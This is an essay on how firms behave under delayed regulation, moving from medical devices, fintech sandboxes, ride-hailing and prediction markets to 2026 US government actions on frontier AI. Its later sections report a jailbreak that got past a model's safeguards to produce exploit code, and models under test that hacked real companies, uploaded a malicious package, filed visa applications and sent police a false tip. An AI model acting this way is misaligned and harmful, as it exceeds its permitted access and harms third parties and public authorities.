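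Figueroa and colleagues also find that competition reduces how much each firm investigates, since looking for harm slows a firm down in the race. In one of their numerical examples, a firm without rivals spends 47.5 percent of its resources on investigating. When two firms compete and the faster developer will almost certainly win, neither spends anything on it. If luck matters more, each spends about 29 percent, and the chance that at least one of them discovers the harm is slightly higher than with a single firm.

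Their results may be too pessimistic about software. They were thinking of products such as asbestos, whose dangers are hard to remove, but a firm that finds a fault in an AI agent can often repair it. It can also do so quietly, while firms in the model can't hide what they find. A firm that can fix a fault before anyone else learns of it has a reason to look for faults, even if it would never volunteer the evidence to a regulator.

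Uncertainty about the eventual rules can make firms either too careful or too careless. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) studies a firm that doesn't know how much care a court will demand after an accident. Suppose the court will judge the firm by how many days it spent testing its door locks. If the firm expects the court to require about 30 days, testing for 35 would make it fairly safe from liability, so it tests a bit more than necessary. But if the court might require anything from one day to a year, five more days barely change the firm's chances of avoiding liability, so it tests too little.

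Kolstad and colleagues contrast car accidents, where the standard is clear, with genetic engineering, where it was not. Frontier AI currently looks more like genetic engineering. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on the liability of firms that develop general-purpose models, and noted that a lawsuit can take years to reach a judgment. They also noted that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's own safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Common industry standards could therefore make the law more predictable before any regulator acts.

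A regulator that claims jurisdiction late can give companies direction or leave them uncertain. In its 2016 bulletin, NHTSA told carmakers what to work on, while the SEC's report on The DAO left crypto firms unsure which other tokens were securities.

When the standard is very unclear, Kolstad and colleagues recommend adding a minimum safety rule, which makes firms take more care. They would set it below the ideal level because the threat of lawsuits will push firms somewhat beyond it. Where firms are already too careful, the rule would make things worse.

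Firms also need to expect that the authority will treat them better for having been careful. An authority that takes every agent offline after one fire, including those that would have opened the door, gives careful firms no advantage. Approval is also less valuable if a later official can reopen it. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) analyses when a regulator should promise never to reopen an approval. Such a promise protects a firm that engaged early, but it prevents the regulator from acting on what it learns after launch.

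The prospect of late regulation is most likely to make firms careless when they expect it to exempt products already on the market, as the FDA planned to do for laboratory tests. If our fire-safety authority did the same, a racing firm would lose little or nothing when the rules took effect, and racing would be worth close to the full $500 million. Each firm would then want to launch as early as possible, before it had finished testing the locks.

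## What have firms done when they expected late regulation?

Some firms went to the regulator first, some launched and waited, and a few moved outside its jurisdiction. Researchers have measured parts of this behaviour for medical devices, British financial start-ups and ride-hailing. Nobody has randomly assigned firms to seek permission or not, so these comparisons leave some doubt about cause.

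### Being first at the FDA

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern measured one disadvantage of early engagement. She studied three decades of FDA approvals of devices such as coronary stents and breast implants. The first device of a new kind spent 34 percent longer in review, or 7.2 months, than the first one to follow it. That implies roughly 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for the follower. Earlier studies of drugs had found that pioneers got through review faster than followers.

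The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, the FDA was unsure how to judge the results of different kinds of study, and the firms were unsure what data to collect. For nine devices on which the FDA later published formal guidance, Stern found that review times for subsequent applicants fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months. The pioneer bears the delay of finding out what the regulator wants, and its competitors benefit from much of what it learns.

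Small firms seem to have avoided being pioneers. In Stern's 2014 version of *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, the share of firms short of money was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among followers.

Comparing devices of the same kind rules out many, but not all, other explanations for the delay. The first firm may have sent in a weaker application. The FDA may also publish guidance once it understands a device, in which case reviews would have sped up anyway. Being first still has other advantages, as Stern agreed when a reader raised the point on IGERT Video Hall, a site where researchers present their work. Most importantly, every firm in the data sought and received approval, so the study can't show whether a pioneer would have done better by selling without it, which would have been illegal for these devices.

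Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compares types of device that the FDA deregulated with types that it didn't. New technologies increased in number and quality among the deregulated types, most of all at small and inexperienced firms. This is better evidence that the cost of approval changes what firms do. But the FDA chose which types to deregulate, and it may have picked those where innovation was already likely to increase.

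### The British sandbox

A *regulatory sandbox* is a supervised trial in which a regulator relaxes some rules for a limited time. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set up the first one in 2015, and more than 50 countries have copied it. Firms test a product on a limited number of customers while FCA staff advise them on the rules.

In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), Giulio Cornelli and colleagues tested whether entering a regulatory sandbox helps firms raise money. Firms entered in batches, so the researchers could compare those already in the sandbox with those that got in later. Firms raised about 15 percent more after entering. In VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, the researchers put the increase at about $700,000 over two years and report that the chance of raising money in a given quarter rose from 6.1 to 9.2 percent.

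They think the sandbox works by reassuring investors who know little about a firm and by lowering the cost of dealing with regulators. Their evidence is that young and small firms gained the most, that more of the money afterwards came from foreign and first-time investors, and that firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same sandbox and found no such gain. They matched each sandbox firm with a similar start-up that had stayed out. The sandbox firms were larger and raised money more often, but they had been stronger before they entered. Their chance of raising money in a given quarter was, if anything, slightly lower afterwards (16 percent, down from 20), though the difference was too small to mean much. On this reading, the FCA attracts or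 selects better firms and doesn't do much to improve them.

It's hard to choose between the two findings. Hellmann and colleagues had only 38 pairs of firms in their funding data, so they could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Cornelli's team reports. They also note that the two teams set up their statistics differently. But a firm may apply to the sandbox just as it prepares to raise money, which would make funding jump even if the sandbox did nothing. The City of London's promotional site, The Global City, is less cautious. Its *When regulation enables innovation* presents the 50 percent and 15 percent figures as a "structural advantage" and reports that applications to the sandbox and a related scheme rose by 49 percent in 2025, to 194.

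Hellmann and colleagues did find that other firms benefited. After a start-up entered the sandbox, more new firms appeared in its industry within two or three quarters, and more of its rivals raised money about a year later. Their example is the first regulated crowdfunding platform, which agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Every later platform could then expect the same treatment. This matches Stern's finding in another industry, but here too a third factor, such as growing interest in one kind of product, could explain both the sandbox applications and the new firms.

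Neither study compares firms that engaged with the regulator to firms that raced ahead. Many of the firms studied couldn't have offered their service lawfully without FCA authorisation, so their only choice was how to approach the regulator.

### Ride-hailing in American cities

Ride-hailing firms could usually choose whether to launch before seeking permission, and they mostly did. Paik, Kang and Seamans (2019) interviewed managers at Uber and its rival Lyft for *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition*, and report that Uber typically didn't ask a city for permission before entering. A launch team spent about eight weeks getting the business running, and local managers dealt with officials afterwards.

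Between 2011 and 2015, 62 of 174 cities studied (36 percent) banned Uber shortly after it arrived, outright or through rules so demanding that at least one ride-hailing firm left. *Uber Über regulation?* (Tzur 2019) examined the 40 largest American cities and found that regulators approved ride-hailing in 31 of them (77.5 percent). They rarely enforced the law harshly, even where the firms were operating illegally.

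The first figure counts initial reactions and the second counts approvals, so the two are compatible. In Paik and colleagues' data, larger cities were somewhat more likely to start with a ban. If nearly four in five of the largest cities approved the service anyway, many of the early bans probably didn't last. Some states also passed laws that overrode hostile cities.

Tzur credits the firms with turning their customers into campaigners, the strategy that Barry and Pollman describe. Paik and colleagues also looked at local politics and found that a mayor who had won more elections was more likely to impose a ban, with each extra term adding about 4 percentage points to the likelihood for a typical city. They think long-serving mayors have closer ties to taxi companies and less to fear from voters. The finding is a correlation, though they checked it in several ways.

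None of this shows that launching first caused the approvals, because there are hardly any cities where a similar firm asked first to compare against. Uber and Lyft offer a partial comparison, since Lyft often left a city when ordered to while Uber often stayed and fought. Uber ended up much larger, but it was also richer to begin with, which is partly why it could afford to stay. Ride-hailing is also a favourable case for firms that launch before asking, because customers liked it and the harm that officials worried about was mostly to taxi companies.

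Valdez (2022), in *The politics of Uber*, compared three cities in the United States and Europe and found that the outcome depended heavily on the rules each city already had. After winning approval, Uber accepted regulation but kept fighting it, which she calls "contentious compliance".

### Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi and Polymarket, two American firms that let people trade event contracts, made opposite choices. An event contract pays a fixed sum if something happens, such as a candidate winning an election. The CFTC, the derivatives regulator, requires an exchange for such contracts to have a licence.

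Kalshi's founders started the company in 2018 and spent about two years persuading the CFTC to license it. They got the licence in November 2020 and opened to the public in 2021. Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, began trading without a licence in about June 2020, according to Baker McKenzie's *US CFTC issues $1.4 million fine against crypto betting service Polymarket* (2022).

On 3 January 2022 the CFTC (2022) fined Polymarket $1.4 million and ordered it to wind down the markets that broke the law. According to Proskauer's *CFTC issues cease and desist order to binary options operator*, the fine would have been higher if the company hadn't cooperated with the investigation. Polymarket then moved its exchange offshore and officially closed it to Americans.

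For a while, Kalshi's licence seemed like a disadvantage. In 2023 the CFTC refused to let Kalshi offer contracts on which party would control Congress. Kalshi sued and won, but it couldn't offer election contracts until October 2024, a month before the vote. Polymarket had been taking bets on the presidential race all year and handled more than $3 billion of them.

But Polymarket's position was riskier than it looked. Federal agents searched its founder's home a week after the election, and the government didn't close its investigations until July 2025, under a new president. That month Polymarket paid $112 million for QCEX, a small exchange that already held a CFTC licence, and by the end of the year the CFTC had cleared Polymarket to serve Americans again.

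Polymarket spent about $113 million on its way back and went nearly four years without lawful access to American customers. The sum was large for a start-up, but not for a company that investors by then valued in the billions. Kalshi used those years to build its business at home, and brokers with their own licences to protect could offer its contracts to their customers. In November 2026 Kalshi had 65 percent of the market by trading volume (Sieroty, 2026, *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*). Early engagement probably helped, but we can't tell how much from two firms and one change of government.

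The licence also didn't protect Kalshi from other regulators. In January 2025 it began offering contracts on sports, which made up 91 percent of its volume by the start of 2026. Once these were on sale, states claimed they were gambling under state laws that were already decades old. On 28 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Nevada, holding that the contracts were sports bets and not the "swaps" that federal law covers, according to CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win*. The same court ruled for two Native American tribes in September, and ReadWrite's *Kalshi Prediction Markets Face Appeals Court Split* (2026) describes the appeals courts as being in conflict.

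When New York sued to stop Kalshi's contracts, the CFTC issued an emergency order directing the company to keep offering them even if the state won (Law360, *CFTC Moves To Shield Kalshi From NY Lawsuit*). On 4 December 2026 the agency approved a rule that allows most sports contracts, though not those on matters such as injuries or referees' decisions. Kalshi's lawyer says this makes the Nevada ruling moot. That seems optimistic, because the court also held that the contracts aren't swaps, and since *Loper Bright* judges decide such questions for themselves.

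### How a stated purpose makes software a medical device

A firm can keep a health app outside FDA regulation by how it describes the app. Under the federal statute, a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body in some other way. The FDA infers this "intended use" mainly from the firm's labels and advertisements, though it can consider other evidence. The counselling app in the earlier example could therefore be a device or a wellness product, which needs no FDA review, depending on how the firm advertised it.

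The makers of Earkick, a mental-health chatbot, showed how easily a firm can switch between medical and self-care language. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the company's website had described Earkick as an "empathetic AI counselor". The company then dropped the medical language and called Earkick a "chatbot for self care".

In July 2025, the FDA took the view that the label matters less when a product measures something doctors use for diagnosis. It sent a warning letter to Whoop, whose wristband estimated its wearers' blood pressure. Whoop said the feature was for wellness only. The FDA answered that blood pressure is so closely tied to diagnosing hypertension that a disclaimer couldn't change the feature's purpose. Whoop disagreed and kept the feature.

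Six months later, on 6 January 2026, the agency largely gave way and revised its wellness guidance. A wearable that estimates blood pressure can now count as a wellness product if the firm makes no medical claims and meets some other conditions. Apple had meanwhile applied for clearance, which it got in September 2025 for a watch feature that warns people of possible hypertension. Apple can therefore tell customers they may have a disease, which Whoop still can't do.

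### Why Woebot closed

Woebot was a chatbot that taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. The psychologist Alison Darcy launched it in 2017 after a two-week trial with 70 students and young adults. In the trial, symptoms of depression fell more among Woebot users than among a group given an e-book. Staff wrote the chatbot's replies in advance, so it couldn't generate a dangerous one. About 1.5 million people used it.

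The company offered the app without FDA review, but it also wanted to sell a version that doctors could prescribe. In 2021 the FDA gave its planned treatment for postpartum depression "breakthrough" status, which offers closer contact with the agency's reviewers. The treatment never received clearance. The company shut the app down on 30 June 2025.

Darcy told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Large language models had made Woebot's scripted conversations look dated, and she wanted to use them, but the FDA hadn't worked out how to review a therapy product built on one. A firm that wanted clearance therefore had to keep the old technology or wait with no end date, which is an extreme form of Stern's pioneer problem.

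Her account may be incomplete, because Woebot might have failed even with a helpful regulator. It had raised more than $100 million and had already shifted its business from the general public towards employers and health systems, and it faced free competitors that could talk about anything. Woebot also wasn't a clear case of early engagement, since it spent eight years in the wellness niche while it sought approval for something more ambitious.

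By then, people who might have used Woebot could use ChatGPT, which no medical regulator had reviewed. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that is over a million people a week, close to the number Woebot had reached in its lifetime. The people in these conversations were in more serious trouble than the students in Woebot's trial, and OpenAI had never advertised ChatGPT as a treatment for them.

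In November 2025 the FDA asked a panel of outside advisers how it should review mental-health devices that use generative AI, none of which it had yet authorised. The panel discussed a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe for depression, and its members worried about how it would respond to a suicidal patient. Those questions apply only to firms that say they treat depression. The FDA was working out standards for firms like Woebot, and the discussion left out the most widely used chatbots because their makers made no such claim.

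### Regulators who don't need the medical label

Other authorities can act without deciding whether a chatbot is a device. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue unfair or deceptive conduct by most kinds of business. On 11 September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, especially for children. The companies included OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters.

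Like NHTSA's questions to comma.ai, the FTC's orders asked for information and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. They came about two weeks after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. A mother had brought a similar suit against Character.AI in 2024. The timing suggests the FTC was responding to these deaths, but the orders also followed weeks of news about Meta's internal rules, which had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

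Companies then began restricting themselves. OpenAI introduced parental controls that September, and in November Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations. Maxwell and colleagues' model would predict such restraint from firms that want to keep regulators away. But these firms mostly acted after families had sued, too late to prevent public anger.

It also didn't stop the states from suing. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading" protections for young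 people and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

These are still allegations. If the states win, they will show that a firm can avoid regulation in advance by not claiming to treat anyone, but still be held liable afterward for what it did say.

### Utah's prescription trial

Doctronic, a start-up whose AI gives medical advice, instead asked for permission first. In January 2026 Utah announced that it would let the company's software renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, without a doctor deciding each case. The arrangement is a regulatory sandbox, in which the state's office of AI policy can relax state rules for a limited time.

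Patients answer questions about their condition and medicines, and the software then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers them to a doctor. It covers about 190 common drugs and leaves out riskier ones such as opioid painkillers. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the software can handle that class alone. Patients pay $4 per renewal, and the company carries malpractice insurance for the AI.

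If the trial goes well, Doctronic will have evidence that no competitor has, although competitors may then get the same permission with less effort. If it goes badly, the state will find out early and can end it. Utah's permission doesn't bind the FDA, which could still decide that the software is a medical device. Kalshi was in the same position when it had permission from only one of two regulators.

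Doctronic could not really have launched without permission. A chatbot can give anyone advice about blood pressure pills, but a pharmacy won't dispense them without a valid prescription. A firm seems much more likely to ask permission first when someone it depends on will otherwise refuse to deal with it. The film companies that applied to the FAA had clients to satisfy, Foundation Medicine wanted insurers to pay, and Kalshi needed brokers. ChatGPT and Uber went straight to the public, and most people didn't ask whether they were licensed.

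### Did they choose the gap or fall into it?

Some firms chose an unregulated niche to avoid rules. George Hotz gave this reason when comma.ai published its code, and Uber moved its cars to Arizona within days of losing its California registrations. Polymarket moved offshore after the CFTC's order. In each case the firm changed its product or location right after a regulator acted, and that timing is about the best evidence of motive an outsider can get.

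ChatGPT seems to have ended up in a regulatory gap by accident. OpenAI released it in November 2022 as a general assistant, and people began using it as a therapist on their own. The company probably didn't make it general to escape the FDA, since a chatbot that can do almost anything is worth far more than one that only treats depression. Hospital laboratories also seem to have ended up in a gap by accident, since they were already running their own tests when Congress gave the FDA power over devices in 1976.

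A firm can also enter a niche without planning to and then decide to stay. By 2025 OpenAI's own counts showed that large numbers of people were confiding in ChatGPT about suicide. In January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's medical records, and stated that the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". This disclaimer helps keep the product outside the definition of a medical device, but it is also a sensible warning about a chatbot that makes mistakes. Both an honest firm and a calculating one would include it, so we can't tell from it which kind of firm OpenAI is.

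Earkick's change of wording is ambiguous in the same way. The company may have been dodging the FDA, or it may have realised that it had promised too much. Whoop's case is a little clearer, because it kept its feature after a written warning. But Whoop seems to have sincerely believed that the FDA was wrong, and the agency later adopted a similar view.

Public records probably make firms look more deliberate than they are, since we hear most about founders who boast of their defiance. They also omit firms that quietly chose a niche and never had an accident. A company's internal documents would show whether it acted deliberately. They might include a lawyer's advice to remove the word "therapy" from a website, or a decision to drop a feature because it would need clearance. Outsiders rarely see such documents unless somebody sues. The states suing OpenAI can demand some of its internal records,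 but its lawyers' advice will normally stay private.

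## Did governments claim authority over frontier AI only after incidents?

Incidents prompted only some of governments' claims to authority over frontier AI. The US government's only legally binding claim over frontier AI models in 2026 was a June export order, which followed the discovery of a flaw that is not reported to have hurt anyone. Two weeks later, the White House persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of a model before the public had used it. The older pattern of governments claiming authority after accidents is clearer in October, when American officials demanded incident reports after models under test had interfered with real organisations. The European Union had passed its AI law two years before these incidents, but that law may not cover them.

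### An order that ruled out licensing

In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave only selected organisations access to it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, traces the president's June order on AI to this announcement. The government was responding to the model's capabilities rather than to an attack.

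President Trump signed the order on 2 June, and it appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking skills. A developer can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together.

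Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that these 30 days come before a release to partners, not the public, and that the order doesn't limit how long a model may then stay with the partners. Officials reportedly planned on 90 days but shortened the period to win over the industry.

Trump also ruled out using the order's section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence for new models. This gave up little legal power, because the order cites no statute that would have let him impose such a licence. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves departments' existing powers. The Commerce Department therefore didn't breach the order when it used export law against a frontier model ten days later, although few firms can have expected it.

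### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations. Fable 5 went to the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that seem to ask for help with a cyberattack. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

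Two days after the launch, Amazon called administration officials. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Fable had identified software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies also called officials.

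It's unclear whether Amazon was looking for flaws on its own initiative. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, officials were looking for problems and not just waiting for one to appear.

On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, the government then gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing an unspecified national security threat. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models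 off for everyone that night.

Lutnick had sent what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. It doesn't have to propose a rule or invite comments first. In August 2022, it used one to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence, and it issued a public rule on such chips about six weeks later.

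A typical letter covers certain goods and buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States. A year earlier, the administration had cancelled its predecessor's export controls on AI models, arguing that they would stifle innovation.

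The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

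The government obtained promises about reporting and future models, though no federal statute required such promises. The FCC similarly obtained a settlement from Madison River in 2005 without a rule to enforce.

### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Suppose an engineer in Paris asks Fable to check some code. The model runs on a server in the United States, and only the question and the reply cross the border. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software remotely in this way is not an export, because the user never receives the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the opinions were still on the department's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

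Congress seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

The department has a better argument about a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. This could cover a French engineer who works with the weights at Anthropic's San Francisco office, but not the engineer in Paris, who never gets them.

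Lutnick cited two legal provisions, and neither fits the order very well. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, but it doesn't settle whether using a model is an export. The other concerns goods that might end up with military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick used it to restrict access for Canadians and Britons too.

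Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a defense the department might raise, that giving someone access to a model might amount to handing over the technology. A rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and use the answers to train a copy, which is called distillation. But in a similar case, the export rules don't count giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export of its source code, even though the recipient could reconstruct that code with a lot of work.

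Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also raises the possibility that an answer containing code for a cyberattack might itself be controlled, because the rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. That would justify controlling dangerous answers, but it could justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop such answers, which was disputed.

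The department would probably have had a good case about the weights and a weak one about ordinary use. Since *Loper Bright*, judges don't have to defer to its reading of the law, and its change of position would count against it. But judges tend to be cautious about national security, and Congress has exempted export controls from the statute people normally use to challenge agency decisions. So a challenger has to show that the department went beyond its powers altogether or violated the Constitution.

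No court ruled on the claim of authority. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, says in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case once access returned. Anthropic itself complied and negotiated. The claim therefore worked in practice but remains legally untested, like the FAA's ban on paid drone flights after Pirker settled.

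### A launch delayed by request

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (25 June 2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

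OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview the next day, but objected in its announcement that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", since it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, then ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) quotes Altman, who runs OpenAI, describing a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

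A source told Axios that the administration had approved OpenAI's release. But a White House official, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release their models.

The official was right about the law, since no statute required OpenAI to ask. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused a similar request. After the Fable order, another official had told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration. In Wu's terms this was an agency threat, and it was stronger than most because the government had carried it out two weeks earlier.

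The request also came without a published standard, whereas carmakers could at least read NHTSA's 2016 bulletin. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours technology, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. The June order was supposed to help by producing a testing framework. Agencies reportedly finished it in early August, but in November The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that they were still keeping it secret.

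### Security measure or punishment?

The government's case rests on how good Mythos-class models are at hacking. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and turned to export controls only after it refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the report seriously. Officials also wanted time to strengthen the government's computer systems before such a model was widely available.

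Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and said that holding every developer to this standard would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities in the company's tests. All eight models it tried could write the same demonstration of an attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, thought the researchers had only asked the kind of questions that people defending a system would ask.

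On the public evidence, Anthropic seems to be right about this particular jailbreak. It named the models it compared, so others could check its results, and the government has published nothing that contradicts them. But the government had other reasons for concern. Outsiders had got past the safeguards within two days of launch, and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills. If important systems were about to be repaired, a delay of a few weeks could have helped a lot.

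The remedy was narrower than that concern. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company then put the same underlying model back on sale less than three weeks after the order. Either the new safeguard and Anthropic's promises reassured officials about the wider risk, or the risk had been smaller than they first said.

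Critics suspected that the government was punishing a company it disliked. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company insisted on limits on the military use of its models, and the two were still in court over the label. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein observed that the order contained no standard that would apply to anyone else, and that the government reportedly did not plan to treat similar models the same way.

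The request to OpenAI later that month weakens this charge, because it suggests that officials were worried about models at this level, whoever made them. But OpenAI got a request and a two-week delay, while Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline and a legal order. This may be because OpenAI agreed and Anthropic didn't. Hostility may also have made officials less patient in negotiating with Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell how much each factor mattered.

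A fair process would make government intervention easier to predict. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agreed that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but called the order the worst form of licensing because it came after launch and without agreed thresholds or formal testing. The Center for American Progress warned that a president could use secret approvals to favour allies, though it accepted that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

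### Tests that reached real systems

Over the summer, developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during the developers' own tests. Unlike the earlier incidents, these involved no misuse by users.

Between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four such cases, which it analysed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its models were doing hacking exercises and had been told that their surroundings were a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, but judged the models reckless because they discounted signs that their targets were real.

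Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

The obvious existing law is the computer crime statute that prosecutors used against Robert Morris over his self-copying program. The June order told the attorney general to prioritize enforcing it against people who use AI to get into computers illegally. But its main offences require knowingly or intentionally accessing a computer without permission. Morris meant to put his program on other people's machines, whereas these developers thought their models were attacking a simulation. A victim could still sue for negligence, since leaving a hacking test connected to the internet looks careless.

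On 29 September company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. The commitments are voluntary, and Trump has called them "morally binding", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The timing suggests that the summer's incidents played a part, but they can't be the only cause, because the administration had been working on arrangements with developers since the spring.

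### "Not optional"

In late September Anthropic discovered that its models had also been using government services. It told the State Department on 8 October that a model being tested had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May, through the public form on the department's website. The department had processed none of them, and the model had not hacked anything. An Anthropic model had separately sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

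On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, responded in a statement that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. They called this process "not optional" and said they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. They also called Anthropic's use of government systems "unauthorized and fraudulent". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the full statement.

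They referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers and told companies to "honor their obligations", but named no statute that required companies to report and no penalty for failing to report. The statement was addressed to every AI company, although one that never signed anything would have no such obligation.

The task force may have some power through one of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC. If a company publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one, the FTC might treat that as deception. But the leaders mentioned no such plan. At the task force's first official meeting, on 15 October, they adopted a charter that gives them 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to a White House account, they didn't discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers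 to report breaches, jailbreaks and other problems.

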